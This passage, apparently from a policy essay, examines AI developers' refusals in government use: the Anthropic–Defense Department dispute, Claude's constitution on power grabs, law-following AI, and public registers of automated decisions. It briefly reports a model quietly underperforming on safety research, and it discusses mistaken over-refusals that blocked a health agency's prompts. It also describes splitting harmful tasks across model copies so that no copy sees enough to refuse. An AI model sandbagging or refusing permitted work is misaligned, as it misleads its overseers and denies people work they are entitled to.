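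The department could also turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. This resembles the strategy of Weingast's ruler, who robs one group and pays the other. If every leading supplier insisted on the same limits, the department would have to accept them or do without the best models, but each supplier can gain by giving way first. Some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently saw a common interest, because they filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

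The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

Replacing a supplier also takes time. Trump gave the department six months to phase out Claude, and in April agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Anthropic's refusal may have mattered most because it turned an obscure contract clause into national news, much as the prosecutors' resignations drew national attention to the order to drop the case against New York's mayor.

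### Refusal built into the model

A limit trained into a model goes with it into classified systems that the supplier can't monitor. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, warns that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and citizens whose cooperation illegitimate power grabs have always needed. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs require, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks.

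The constitution gives Claude three questions for judging whether a use of power is legitimate:

- whether the process is widely recognized as fair, or relies on fraud, coercion or getting around the constitution
- whether elections, courts, the press or other institutions can still check the power
- whether people are acting openly or concealing what they do

The absolute ban in Claude's constitution covers only especially severe and flagrant attempts to seize power, and Claude has to use judgment about the rest. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that the constitution encourages refusal rather than just permitting it.

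Salami tactics are hard for this approach to handle, because a small step such as summarizing a file or drafting a letter is not a flagrant seizure of power. The constitution suggests that Claude treat its answers as general policies, which may help it notice when someone has split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But the constitution also acknowledges that Claude often lacks context and may be the target of deliberate deception. If a ministry gives each piece to a separate copy of the model, each copy may see too little to object.

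Another gap is that the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, while the department used versions built for national security work. Anthropic can also change the document easily, although thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make amendments difficult.

The ruling in Washington increases the risk of replacement. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If the government can exclude a supplier because its model might be built to refuse, companies that want government contracts have a strong reason to build models that don't refuse.

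*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more limited kind of refusal, in which AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. If legislation required this of every system the government used, switching suppliers would not help an official who wanted something illegal done.

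This would be a good safeguard against a self-coup like the one in South Korea, where the order was plainly unlawful. It would protect much less against a leader who changes the law first. An agent also has to follow someone's reading of the law, and choosing one would be difficult in a country like Poland, where two camps disagree about who the constitutional judges are.

To address bad laws, Anthropic's constitution says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on whether the law requires them. This would protect against more kinds of abuse, but it also relies more on the political judgment of a private company and its model.

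### Should developers have this power?

Voters can remove a president but not the people who train AI models. After an earlier ruling in the case, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over its lawful military uses.

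Refusals can also be mistaken. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but there may be no time for that in a battle. Katsas's opinion raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important military operations to fail.

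One reply is that companies are generally free not to sell. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin accepted that the department may choose another supplier. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

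A model that carries out every order isn't politically neutral. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" of a model lets the executive decide what is lawful until a court rules otherwise, and a court may never review a secret program.

These are good reasons to let companies refuse, but they only weakly support letting companies decide where the limits should be. Congress could ban or allow the two uses Anthropic objected to, and its decision would apply to every supplier. The department and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, which gives them a chance to find some mistaken refusals before an operation depends on the model.

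Refusal is also more compatible with democracy when it is open. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should make clear when it isn't helping. By contrast, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research. When a refusal is open, officials can correct a mistake or find another way to do the job, and then answer for that choice.

### Counting what has changed

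The Netherlands and Britain publish registers of the algorithms their governments use, and US agencies publish inventories of their AI. The US inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. If agencies keep these lists complete, outsiders can see growth in government use of AI that they couldn't see from any single purchase. In November 2024 The Guardian found that no British government department had registered an AI system since ministers said registration would become mandatory. Departments have published dozens of entries since then.

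A register would miss most of what happened in the benefits office, because it might have a single entry for the same software at all five steps. Counting the decisions made without a human would reveal more, but only from step 4, when the number jumps from 0 to 900. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision in the cases with the greatest impact. Step 3 would satisfy even that rule, although by then caseworkers spend three minutes on each suspension instead of forty.

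The office could therefore publish the hours caseworkers spend and how often they reject what the software proposes. Auditors could insert obviously wrong letters and count how many the caseworkers catch. As with democracy scores, the results should be compared with the situation before the first step, not with the previous year.

A law could then require a parliamentary vote before caseworker hours fall below half their original level. Step 2 would leave them at 75 percent and could go ahead without a vote, while step 3 would cut them to 7.5 percent and require one. The rule would sometimes require a vote on software that saves time without weakening anyone's judgment, but the only harm would be an unnecessary debate.

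Automated decisions are hardest to count in the agencies where they could do the most damage. Police and migration authorities enter their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's register that the public can't see, and the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories of their AI systems as other US agencies do. All these agencies could still publish how many people their software singled out and how often an officer disagreed, without revealing how the software works. If those totals are too sensitive to publish, the agencies could share them privately with a legislative committee, but a committee controlled by the leader's party may not want to tell anyone what it learns.
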